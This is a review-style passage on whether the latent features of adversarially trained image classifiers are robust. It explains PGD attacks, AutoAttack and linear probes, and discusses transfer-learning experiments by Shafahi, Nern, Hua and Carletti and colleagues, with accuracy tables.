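# Are the latent features of adversarially robust networks themselves robust?

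## Adversarial training, latent features and three ways to test them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker who knows the network can usually make it mislabel a picture by altering the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered in this way, has withstood improved attacks better than other defences.

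Most researchers who work on adversarial training study whether a network's final label survives an attack. Engineers also reuse trained networks by removing the last layer and building something new on the numbers that the earlier layers compute. These numbers are the network's latent features, and whether they are robust is a separate question from whether the label is. Researchers have given three different answers, partly because they meant different things by "robust".

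### Adversarial examples and how to find them

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a network correctly labels an image of a dog. An attacker then changes each number by at most 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The picture still shows the same dog, but the network now labels it "frog". The altered picture is called an adversarial example. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% after an attack of this size.

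The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the attacker's change, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so the dog example has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 once the pixel values are rescaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which an attacker can use up by changing every value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, or by changing only one value by half its range. Budgets have to be small for the test to be meaningful. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey.

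Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method. It starts at a random point within the budget around the original image $x$, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point, and then it repeats the whole step. For an ℓ∞ budget one step is

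$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the right label, $\alpha$ the step size, $S$ the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ the projection back into it. With an ℓ2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$, instead of its signs. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps.

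Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low under that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so each training step runs PGD against the current weights and then updates them on the attacked images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 (on the 0–255 scale). Because PGD may miss the worst change, the method does not guarantee that the neighbourhood of an image is free of adversarial examples, as Silva and Najafirad (2020) stress in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial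 Robustness*.

### What robustness costs, and how far to trust the numbers

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered the images within the budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% natural accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under the PGD-20 attack.

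That loss of about eight points is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained models. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one, but all the ImageNet comparisons used the same one. On average, the robust models trailed by 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, by 3.50 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and by 8.52 points on ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs in a thousand classes.

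Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training must reduce accuracy. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) reports that early work considered the tension between accuracy and robustness inherent, while later work found that the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust in principle. For latent features, it is more useful to ask why accuracy drops. Adversarial training may stop the network from computing predictive but fragile features, or the network may still compute them but give them little weight in its last layer. Replacing the last layer is safe in the first case, but in the second the new layer may rely on the fragile features.

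Robust accuracy is always measured under a particular attack, and the true worst-case accuracy can only be lower. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network's accuracy fell from 93.2% under one run of 40 steps to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. More steps don't always make the attack stronger, though. Some networks have gradients that are useless to an attacker (gradient masking), so PGD stalls and measured robustness is high even though there are adversarial examples close to the original inputs.

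The usual remedy is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that tune their own step size and use different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary; and Square, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) reports that a large-scale study with AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original robustness evaluations it repeated. In an extreme case from the appendix of *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face classifier with a privacy defence called MID kept 88.8% accuracy against Square alone, 0.9% against each PGD variant, and 0% overall.

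This matters more for some networks than for others in the older experiments on latent features, most of which report PGD-20. RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' defence at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below their own PGD-20 figure (the natural accuracies also differ slightly, so the weights may not be identical). PGD-20 is therefore roughly right for a plain adversarially trained network. But a gap of one or two points between two classifiers under PGD-20 is weak evidence that one is more robust, and a classifier with an unusual new part should be tested with a stronger attack.

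AutoAttack can overstate robustness. MeanSparse, which modifies the activations of an already trained robust network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its extra operator lowered that to 73.10%. The top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 was therefore the network MeanSparse builds on, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). That network was trained with 300 million synthetic images and has 93.68% natural and 73.71% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with further scaling, and estimate that people do no better, because some attacked images no longer show their original class.

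On ImageNet, the best entry in Bunzel's tables has 62.12% robust and 78.80% natural accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255. The robust accuracy is a raw AutoAttack score, not corrected as MeanSparse's was on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher figure, 71.0% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

### Feature extractor, head and linear probe

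To study latent features, we split the network into a feature extractor $f$ and a head $g$. The extractor is everything up to the layer of interest, by default everything before the last linear layer, and its output $z = f(x)$ is the vector of latent features. The head turns $z$ into a score for each class, usually by the linear rule $g(z) = Wz + b$, so the whole classifier is $g(f(x))$. In a ResNet-18, a common small convolutional network, $z$ has 512 entries. A head for ten classes then has 5,130 trainable parameters, while the extractor has about eleven million.

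The head is a tiny part of the network, and replacing it takes little compute. A linear probe is a new linear head that a researcher trains on the outputs of a frozen extractor to find out what those outputs contain. If the probe predicts the label well, $z$ contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but this doesn't show that the original head used it. A poor result is harder to interpret, since the information could be present in a form that no weighted sum recovers.

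### Useful features and robustly useful features

"Feature" has so far meant an entry of $z$. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the word a wider and more exact sense, and much of the later argument depends on it. They take a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is then any function $\varphi$ from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is ρ-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

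$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot \varphi(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation holds up when an attacker picks the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot \varphi(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, and the infimum is the lowest value that the attacker can force. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition with a ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps on natural images, but under attack it points, on average, to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage such a feature, because the loss depends only on how well the feature predicts. Adversarial training does, because the attacker reverses the feature at each training step.

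Ilyas and colleagues also showed that such features exist in real data. They altered training images slightly so that an ordinary network would assign each one to another class, relabelled the images with that class, and trained a new network on them. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network did well on the original, correctly labelled test images.

Not everyone accepts the account in full. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns should be called features, because truly useful features should be enough to learn good representations from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the definitions but adds "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that exploit blind spots of one set of weights rather than any predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such examples in a footnote.

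Under this definition, a single neuron in the last hidden layer, any weighted sum of neurons, and the output of the whole classifier are all features. When Ilyas and colleagues need the features that a given network uses, for example to build a training set from a robust model's features, they take the activations before the last layer. But even if each neuron is robust on its own, a combination of them can be fragile.

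A constructed example shows that a head can be fragile even when both neurons it uses are robustly useful. Let $r$ be a signal that no permitted change can move. It equals the correct label $y$ on 90% of images and $-y$ on the other 10%. Let $t$ be a signal that equals $0.1y$ on every image, and that an attacker can turn into $-0.1y$. The extractor outputs $z_1 = r + t$ and $z_2 = r$. The average of $y \cdot z_1$ is 0.9 on natural images and 0.7 under attack, while the average of $y \cdot z_2$ is 0.8 in both conditions, so both neurons are robustly useful. But their difference is $t$. A head that predicts the sign of $z_2$ is right on 90% of images with or without an attack, while a head that predicts the sign of $z_1 - z_2$ is right on every natural image and wrong on every attacked one.

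Training a new head on natural images alone does not favour the first head over the second, which is more accurate.

### Three meanings of "the latent features are robust"

The displacement test asks how far an attacker can move the latent features by changing the image within the budget. The quantity is

$$D(x) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \left\| f(x+\delta) - f(x) \right\|_2$$

and in practice PGD estimates it, with the distance in latent space in place of the classification loss. The appeal of the test is that it needs no head and no labels. If $D(x)$ is small, every head that keeps a wide enough margin around $f(x)$ will give the same answer before and after the attack.

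A small displacement doesn't protect a head with a small margin, though. In the two-neuron example, the attacker can shift $z$ by only 0.2, which is small compared with the distance of about 3 between typical vectors of the two classes, but the head that uses $z_1 - z_2$ still fails on every image. The displacement also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing all latent features by 100 and multiplying the head's weights by 100 leaves the classifier unchanged but makes the displacement a hundred times smaller. Any reported displacement therefore needs something to compare it with, such as the distance between classes.

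In the new-head test, a researcher freezes the extractor, trains a new head on it, and attacks the whole model at its input. Of the three tests, this is the closest to how people reuse networks. A pass shows that the extractor's resistance carried over to this head, with this training and within this attack budget. Another head could still be fragile, as in the two-neuron case, where the same extractor has one robust head and one fragile one. A failure shows that $z$ contains predictive directions that an attacker can reverse by changing the image, and that the new head learned to use them. The original classifier can still be robust, even though its head uses the same features.

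The result may therefore depend on whether the researcher trains the new head on natural images (a clean-trained head) or on attacked ones (an adversarially trained head). It may also depend on the network. Shafahi and colleagues (2019) retrained the head of one robust model on natural images and saw no loss of robustness. But Carletti and colleagues ran the same kind of test on many models and usually found that natural accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

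The activation attack perturbs the latent features directly and leaves the image unchanged. The attacker adds a vector $\eta$ of limited length to $z$, passes $z + \eta$ to the layers above, and looks for the $\eta$ that does the most damage. When those layers are just a linear head, the shortest shift that changes the decision from class $i$ to class $j$ has a closed form. Its length is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by $\|w_i - w_j\|_2$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the rows of $W$ for those classes. At an earlier layer, the attacker needs PGD again. Kumari and colleagues (2019) used attacks of this kind to argue that the inner layers of adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable.

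To pass this test, the layers above must tolerate every shift of the given size, including shifts that no image could cause, so a failure can seem more serious than it is. In the two-neuron example, an attacker with direct access to $z$ can fool even the good head by moving $z_2$ a little more than 1. No permitted change to the image does that, because $r$ can't be moved through the input. Failing the activation attack test is evidence of danger to users only if an attacker can produce the damaging activations through the image or tamper with the activations directly.

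Displacement and activation attacks can be combined to test whether a head is safe. If the largest shift that an image attack can cause is smaller than the smallest shift that changes the label, no attack within the budget succeeds. The good head meets this condition, with values of 0.2 and 1, but the fragile head does not, with values of 0.2 and about 0.07. However, the guarantee requires the true maximum and minimum, and PGD only estimates them. It errs by underestimating the maximum and overestimating the minimum, which makes a head look safer than it is.

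These tests can give different results for the same network, and each of the three views in the literature relies on a different part of this evidence. On one view, adversarial training produces a robust feature extractor, so a new head on top of it is also robust. On another, the latent space contains both robust and fragile predictive features, and the original head is robust because it gives the fragile ones little weight. On the third, the inner layers stay fragile even when the network as a whole resists attack, so small shifts in their activations can still change its prediction.

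## The view that robust networks contain robust feature extractors

Transfer learning means taking a network that someone else trained on a large dataset (the source) and adapting it to a new task (the target), often with few images and little computing power. Adversarial training is poorly suited to these conditions, because running an attack at every step often makes training at least ten times slower, and robustness suffers when the training set is small. If the source network already provided robust features, engineers could skip adversarial training on the target.

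Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* that an adversarially trained network owes its robustness mainly to its feature extractor, so a new head placed on that extractor inherits at least part of it. In their main experiments, they trained the new parts of each network on natural images only, so any robustness in the finished model must have come from the source network.

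### Retraining the last blocks on natural images

In their first experiment, they retrained parts of robust networks on the same dataset each network was first trained on. They used the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a Wide-ResNet 32-10 (a convolutional network with 32 layers, ten times wider than the basic design), and trained a second one in the same way on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last block to random weights, and trained it on natural images for 20,000 steps with the earlier blocks fixed. They then attacked the resulting network with PGD-20 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on down to the first.

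Before any retraining, the CIFAR-100 network had 22.76% robust accuracy, about half that of the CIFAR-10 network. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layers, neither network's robust accuracy fell. Robustness rose slightly when they retrained just the fully connected layer and the batch-normalisation block before it, which rescales the activations. Robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

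This is good evidence for their view. If the last layer's input had contained fragile features that were both predictive and easy to find, the new head should have learned to use them, as the bad head did in the two-neuron example. On these two networks, it apparently didn't. How the head was trained may explain why Carletti and colleagues usually found that other models lost robustness.

Robustness had to collapse eventually, since retraining all 17 blocks on natural images is ordinary training, but it dropped well before that point. Natural training built a fragile classifier on activations from further down the same robust network. So "robust feature extractor" has to mean the network up to nearly its last layer. An engineer who cuts it lower and retrains everything above the cut on natural images should not expect to keep the robustness.

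### Transfer with a frozen extractor

Shafahi and colleagues then tested transfer to new tasks. They froze the feature extractors of robust and ordinarily trained networks and trained a new linear head on each, using natural images from the target dataset. For the ImageNet transfers, they used a ResNet-50 that they had trained with a variant of adversarial training that takes less compute, and they enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels a side to fit it. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a network that either they or Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially on the target dataset.

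| Source → target | ℓ∞ budget | Standard source: natural / robust | Robust source: natural / robust | Adversarial training on target: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05% / 0.00% | 72.05% / 17.70% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66% / 0.00% | 41.59% / 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49% / 0.01% | 88.33% / 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84% / 0.05% | 68.88% / 15.21% | 29.54% |

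Heads on a robust extractor have some robustness even though they were trained without attacked images, whereas heads on a standard extractor have essentially none. That difference can only come from the extractor.

Only part of the robustness carries over to the new task. The ImageNet network that Shafahi and colleagues used was right on 59.05% of natural ImageNet images and kept about 46% of those correct answers under attack, while the model transferred from it to CIFAR-10 kept only about 26% of its own. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the share fell from 38% to 25%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 kept 53%. Shafahi and colleagues instead compare robust accuracy, pointing out that the ImageNet network had about 27% on ImageNet and that the CIFAR-10 model kept most of it. This comparison overstates how much robustness transfers, because ImageNet has a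 thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would already score 10% under any attack.

A similar problem affects their experiment splitting CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes. They trained a robust source network on one half, then fitted a new head for each half. The two heads averaged 61.72% natural and 20.51% robust accuracy, compared with 59.87% and 22.76% for a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes. They conclude that the transferred classifier matches the adversarially trained one in accuracy. But each of their heads chose among 50 labels instead of 100, which is an easier task.

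Transfer has practical advantages. It needs no attacks during training on the target dataset, and the ImageNet transfers had considerably better natural accuracy than ResNet-50s adversarially trained on enlarged CIFAR images. (*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) tested on twelve datasets whether robust features help natural accuracy more generally.) Shafahi and colleagues also cut CIFAR-100 down to a few images per class. There, the frozen robust extractor had higher natural and robust accuracy than both adversarial training from scratch and adversarial fine-tuning of the ImageNet network. With more data, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness but took about three times as much computation.

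### Deeper heads, and a misleading attack

A head with several layers might use fragile patterns that a linear head misses, in which case more complex models built on robust features might not be robust. To test this, Shafahi and colleagues put multi-layer heads on the robust ImageNet extractor, with 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, and trained them on natural CIFAR-100 images. The linear head had reached 88.84% accuracy on its training images. A head with one hidden layer reached 100%, but was no more accurate on new images.

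Under PGD-20, robust accuracy rose with every added layer, even on the standard extractor, which should have had no robustness. Heads with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 hidden layers on that extractor scored 0.00%, 0.03%, 0.09%, 0.31% and 6.61%.

They suspected the attack. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which a classifier computes by turning its scores $s_k$ into probabilities $p_k$ with the softmax function. The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is

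$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the right class $y$ and 0 for every other class. A head that fits its training data perfectly tends to be extremely confident, with $p_y$ close to 1 and the other probabilities close to 0. Every entry of the gradient is then almost zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. This is a case of gradient masking.

The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack avoids the problem by using the raw scores. It is designed to raise the score of the best wrong class above that of the right one, and the difference between these scores does not flatten out when the classifier is confident. With 20 steps of CW, the robust accuracy of the heads on the standard extractor fell to 0.00%. The heads on the robust extractor stayed robust regardless of how many layers they had.

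This strengthens the case considerably, since these heads had enough capacity to memorise the training set and still did not become fragile. In the block experiment, by contrast, retraining several blocks on natural images did destroy robustness. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it suggests that the number of retrained layers does not fully explain the different results. The last blocks of a robust network may remove or weaken fragile information that the earlier activations still contain.

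### Fine-tuning the whole network

Freezing the extractor lowers natural accuracy, as the table shows. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train all the weights on the target data. Shafahi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on natural images can destroy the robustness learned from the source, an example of catastrophic forgetting.

To prevent it, they adapted a method called Learning without Forgetting. They added a penalty to the training loss that keeps the new latent features close to those of the original robust network:

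$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L\big(g_w(f_\theta(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \big\| f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x) \big\|_2$$

Here $f_{\theta^*}$ is the original extractor, $f_\theta$ the one being trained, $g_w$ the new head and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. They trained only the head for the first half of the run, then the whole network at a lower learning rate. Because the original extractor never changes, they computed its features once for each training image and stored them. That ruled out the usual random crops and flips, which would have changed the features too much. With a robust CIFAR-100 source and CIFAR-10 as the target, the results were as follows.

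| Penalty strength λ | Robust accuracy (PGD-20, 8/255) | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.61% | 89.07% |
| 0.001 | 4.70% | 86.15% |
| 0.0025 | 15.42% | 81.90% |
| 0.005 | 17.61% | 79.35% |
| 0.01 | 17.55% | 77.73% |
| 0.1 | 18.62% | 73.39% |
| Frozen extractor | 17.70% | 72.05% |

With almost no penalty, the network classifies natural images well but loses nearly all its robustness. At λ = 0.005, it is as robust as the frozen version and more than seven percentage points more accurate on natural images. This is the most useful setting, but Shafahi and colleagues overstate slightly when they call such natural accuracy comparable to that of a standard source. The standard source scored 83.05% with its extractor frozen, and fine-tuning would presumably raise that.

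The penalty compares features only on natural images, so it doesn't directly limit how far an attacker can move them. Robustness probably persists because training starts from the robust weights and a strong penalty discourages large changes to them, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

They also used the penalty without changing the dataset, by training a robust network further on natural images from its own classes. On CIFAR-100, the best trade-off raised natural accuracy from 59.87% to 61.38% and robust accuracy from 22.76% to 23.95%. On CIFAR-10, both rose by less than one point. These gains in robustness under PGD-20 are too small to rely on, but the networks evidently did not become less robust.

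### The extractor as a filter

Shafahi and colleagues explain these results by comparing a robust feature extractor to a filter that lets through the parts of an image that matter for its class and ignores the rest. As direct evidence, they plotted how the loss of a transferred CIFAR-100 classifier responds to each pixel, which shows the direction in which an attacker would change the image. When the source network was a robust ImageNet model, the patterns looked like the class the attack was pushing the image towards, even though the source network had learned different classes. The patterns from a standard source network did not. Adding one or two hidden layers to the head made no difference.

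They present the filter as speculation when they introduce it, and it should stay that way. A few gradient pictures show what an attack looks like, but not how much damage it does. If the filter were perfect, a clean-trained head would lose hardly any of its accuracy under attack, because it would have only robust information to work with. Instead, the CIFAR-10 heads lost about three quarters of their correct answers. Either the extractor lets a good deal of fragile information through, or it filters well only on the kind of images it was trained on. (A lemma by Terzi and colleagues gives the view a mathematical argument, which needs separate treatment.)

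### What later experiments confirmed, and where they found limits

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, ran the closest replication, using transformers instead of convolutional networks. They took image transformers that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet, fitted new heads on natural images and attacked with PGD-10 at 8/255, twice the budget used in the source's training. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, had earlier compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of robust networks from RobustBench. The table compares the two approaches. Comparisons within a row are the safest because the studies used different networks.

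| Study | Source → target | Frozen extractor: natural / robust | Full fine-tuning: natural / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues (Swin transformer) | ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.33% / 21.91% | 98.66% / 0.92% |
| Hua and colleagues (Swin transformer) | ImageNet → Caltech-256 | 85.01% / 47.10% | 87.89% / 0.16% |
| Nern and colleagues | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| Nern and colleagues | ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
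| Nern and colleagues | ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| Nern and colleagues | ImageNet → Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

The first three rows repeat the pattern of 2019. The best case is Caltech-256, a collection of ordinary object photographs, where the clean-trained head had 47.10% robust accuracy, almost as much as the 49.13% that Hua and colleagues got by adversarially fine-tuning the entire network. They also trained a linear head on a standard extractor using attacked images, but its robust accuracy stayed below 5% on both datasets. A linear head evidently can't make up for a fragile extractor, so this part of the view looks secure. The dispute is over whether a robust extractor is enough.

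The lower rows show that this view needs limits, because the ImageNet network's feature extractor is robust on images like those it was trained on but can be very fragile on others. Nern and colleagues ran the displacement test and averaged the result over each dataset. Under attack, the network's features moved by 1.27 on ImageNet images, 2.75 on Intel Image (scenery photographs), 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images (originally tiny greyscale pictures of clothes). The frozen heads' robust accuracy falls in the same order, from 85.3% on Intel Image to 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Fashion-MNIST. All these displacements come from one extractor, so a difference in the scale of its features can't explain them.

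This also helps explain why robustness transfers better between similar datasets, as Shafahi and colleagues noticed in 2019. Hua and colleagues found a related pattern in 51 models on five datasets. The closer a linear head trained on clean data came to full fine-tuning in natural accuracy, the closer an adversarially trained linear head tended to come to full adversarial fine-tuning in robustness (a correlation of 0.896).

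The two studies had opposite results when fine-tuning networks from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning destroyed the robustness of Hua and colleagues' network but more than doubled that of Nern and colleagues' network. Nern and colleagues suggest, only as a first indication, that a large displacement before transfer may be a sign that an extractor needs fine-tuning. Earlier, *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) found that networks made robust on ImageNet did not stay robust on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning, though it framed robustness mainly in terms of changed image conditions rather than deliberate attacks.

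The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which layer is changed. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, ranked the layers of robust networks by how much the loss on attacked images could rise when they altered one layer's weights by up to 10%. They then fine-tuned the least sensitive layer on natural images and blended the new weights with the old. Natural accuracy rose by around 1.5 points with no loss of robustness. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that layer was in the second of four stages, while fine-tuning a layer in the last stage gave the worst trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness. So some layers of an extractor can tolerate training on natural images, but a layer's distance from the output doesn't determine whether it can.

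The reported robust accuracies of transferred models may also be too high. Hua and colleagues' adversarially trained linear head on CIFAR-10 scored 37.30% under PGD-10 but 26.6% under AutoAttack. The fully fine-tuned network fell only from 59.12% to 54.9%. Shafahi and colleagues used PGD-20 and CW-20, so their transferred models might score several points lower under AutoAttack. They would probably still score well above models built on standard extractors, which score practically zero.

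*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) derives conditions under which a model trained on clean data inherits robustness from its source model. The result covers a simplified network and requires each hidden unit to respond to a single underlying feature, a condition that real networks may not meet.

More recent experiments mostly use adversarial training on the target task as well, so they test how useful a robust extractor is as a starting point rather than whether a head trained on clean data inherits its robustness. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks on six datasets this way. Robustly pretrained networks were clearly best when little compute was available for fine-tuning, but robust pretraining gave limited gains in larger networks. With enough compute, ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets did best.

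Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, note that nearly all widely used public networks are non-robust, but earlier robust fine-tuning methods assumed a robust starting network. They found that adversarial fine-tuning of a standard network often fails if it uses the full attack budget from the start. On a dataset of aircraft types, a standard vision transformer ended with 6.40% natural and 2.80% robust accuracy at 4/255. When they started from a budget of zero and raised it gradually, the same network reached 58.60% and 13.20%. A robust starting network is therefore not essential if engineers are willing to retrain the extractor adversarially. In 2026, a single encoder that stays robust across many tasks without retraining for each was still a design goal. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained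 Encoders* (2026) pursues this goal by adversarially tuning encoders after their release.

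## The view that the latent space mixes robust and non-robust features

In 2022, Carletti and colleagues put new heads on robust networks and found that robustness usually fell. They inferred that the original heads had not been using the fragile features in the latent space, and concluded that this space is "not inherently robust, contrary to common belief".

Ilyas and colleagues relied on that belief when they made a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only robust features. They used gradient descent to construct new training images from a robust network's latent features. If those features carried only robust information, ordinary training on the new images should have produced a robust network. The resulting network was significantly more robust than an ordinary one, but still weak. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, measured 9.63% robust accuracy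 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for a ResNet-18 trained on this dataset, compared with 0.39% after ordinary training on the original images and 54.61% after adversarial training. Constructing the images may have introduced some non-robust information, so this result doesn't settle whether the latent features themselves contained any.

### New heads on nineteen robust networks

Carletti and colleagues ran a more direct test. They doubted that Shafahi and colleagues' result would hold beyond the little that Shafahi's team had tested. They were also puzzled that other researchers could reconstruct images from the latent features of robust networks. If the features hold that much detail, it is odd that robust networks are less accurate on natural images, unless the head ignores some of that detail.

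Carletti and colleagues tested networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained ResNet-18s themselves, and for ImageNet they used public models of three sizes. They froze each extractor, reset the linear head to random weights and trained it for 15 epochs (passes through the training set) on natural images from the network's original task. They then ran PGD-20 against both the original classifier and the one with the new head, using the same budget as in training.

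| Dataset (ResNet-18) | ε (ℓ2) | Natural accuracy: original → new head | Robust accuracy: original → new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 88.34% → 88.78% | 68.30% → 67.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 80.14% → 82.53% | 51.44% → 46.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 64.43% → 72.23% | 33.38% → 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 59.25% → 67.69% | 22.85% → 8.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 46.54% → 56.48% | 16.26% → 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 63.68% → 64.16% | 36.07% → 36.67% |
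| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 57.97% → 57.60% | 22.50% → 21.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 49.73% → 52.34% | 13.07% → 8.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 37.41% → 46.03% | 9.54% → 4.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 27.42% → 39.56% | 6.35% → 1.67% |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, the new head had more than eight points higher natural accuracy than the original classifier, but fourteen points lower robust accuracy. Under attack, 39% of the original classifier's correct predictions stayed correct, compared with 13% of the new head's. The new head's robust accuracy of 8.71% is below the 10% it would get by giving every image the same label.

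| ImageNet network | ε (ℓ2) | Natural accuracy: original → new head | Robust accuracy: original → new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 65.48% → 65.85% | 55.15% → 54.20% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 53.12% → 55.07% | 31.05% → 27.17% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 45.59% → 49.18% | 21.85% → 16.93% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 73.16% → 73.19% | 63.41% → 62.31% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 62.83% → 64.06% | 38.94% → 34.53% |
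| ResNet-50 | 5 | 56.13% → 58.70% | 27.78% → 22.10% |
| Wide ResNet-50 ×2 | 0.5 | 75.11% → 74.87% | 65.85% → 64.85% |
| Wide ResNet-50 ×2 | 3 | 66.90% → 67.48% | 41.70% → 37.69% |
| Wide ResNet-50 ×2 | 5 | 60.94% → 62.73% | 30.61% → 25.28% |

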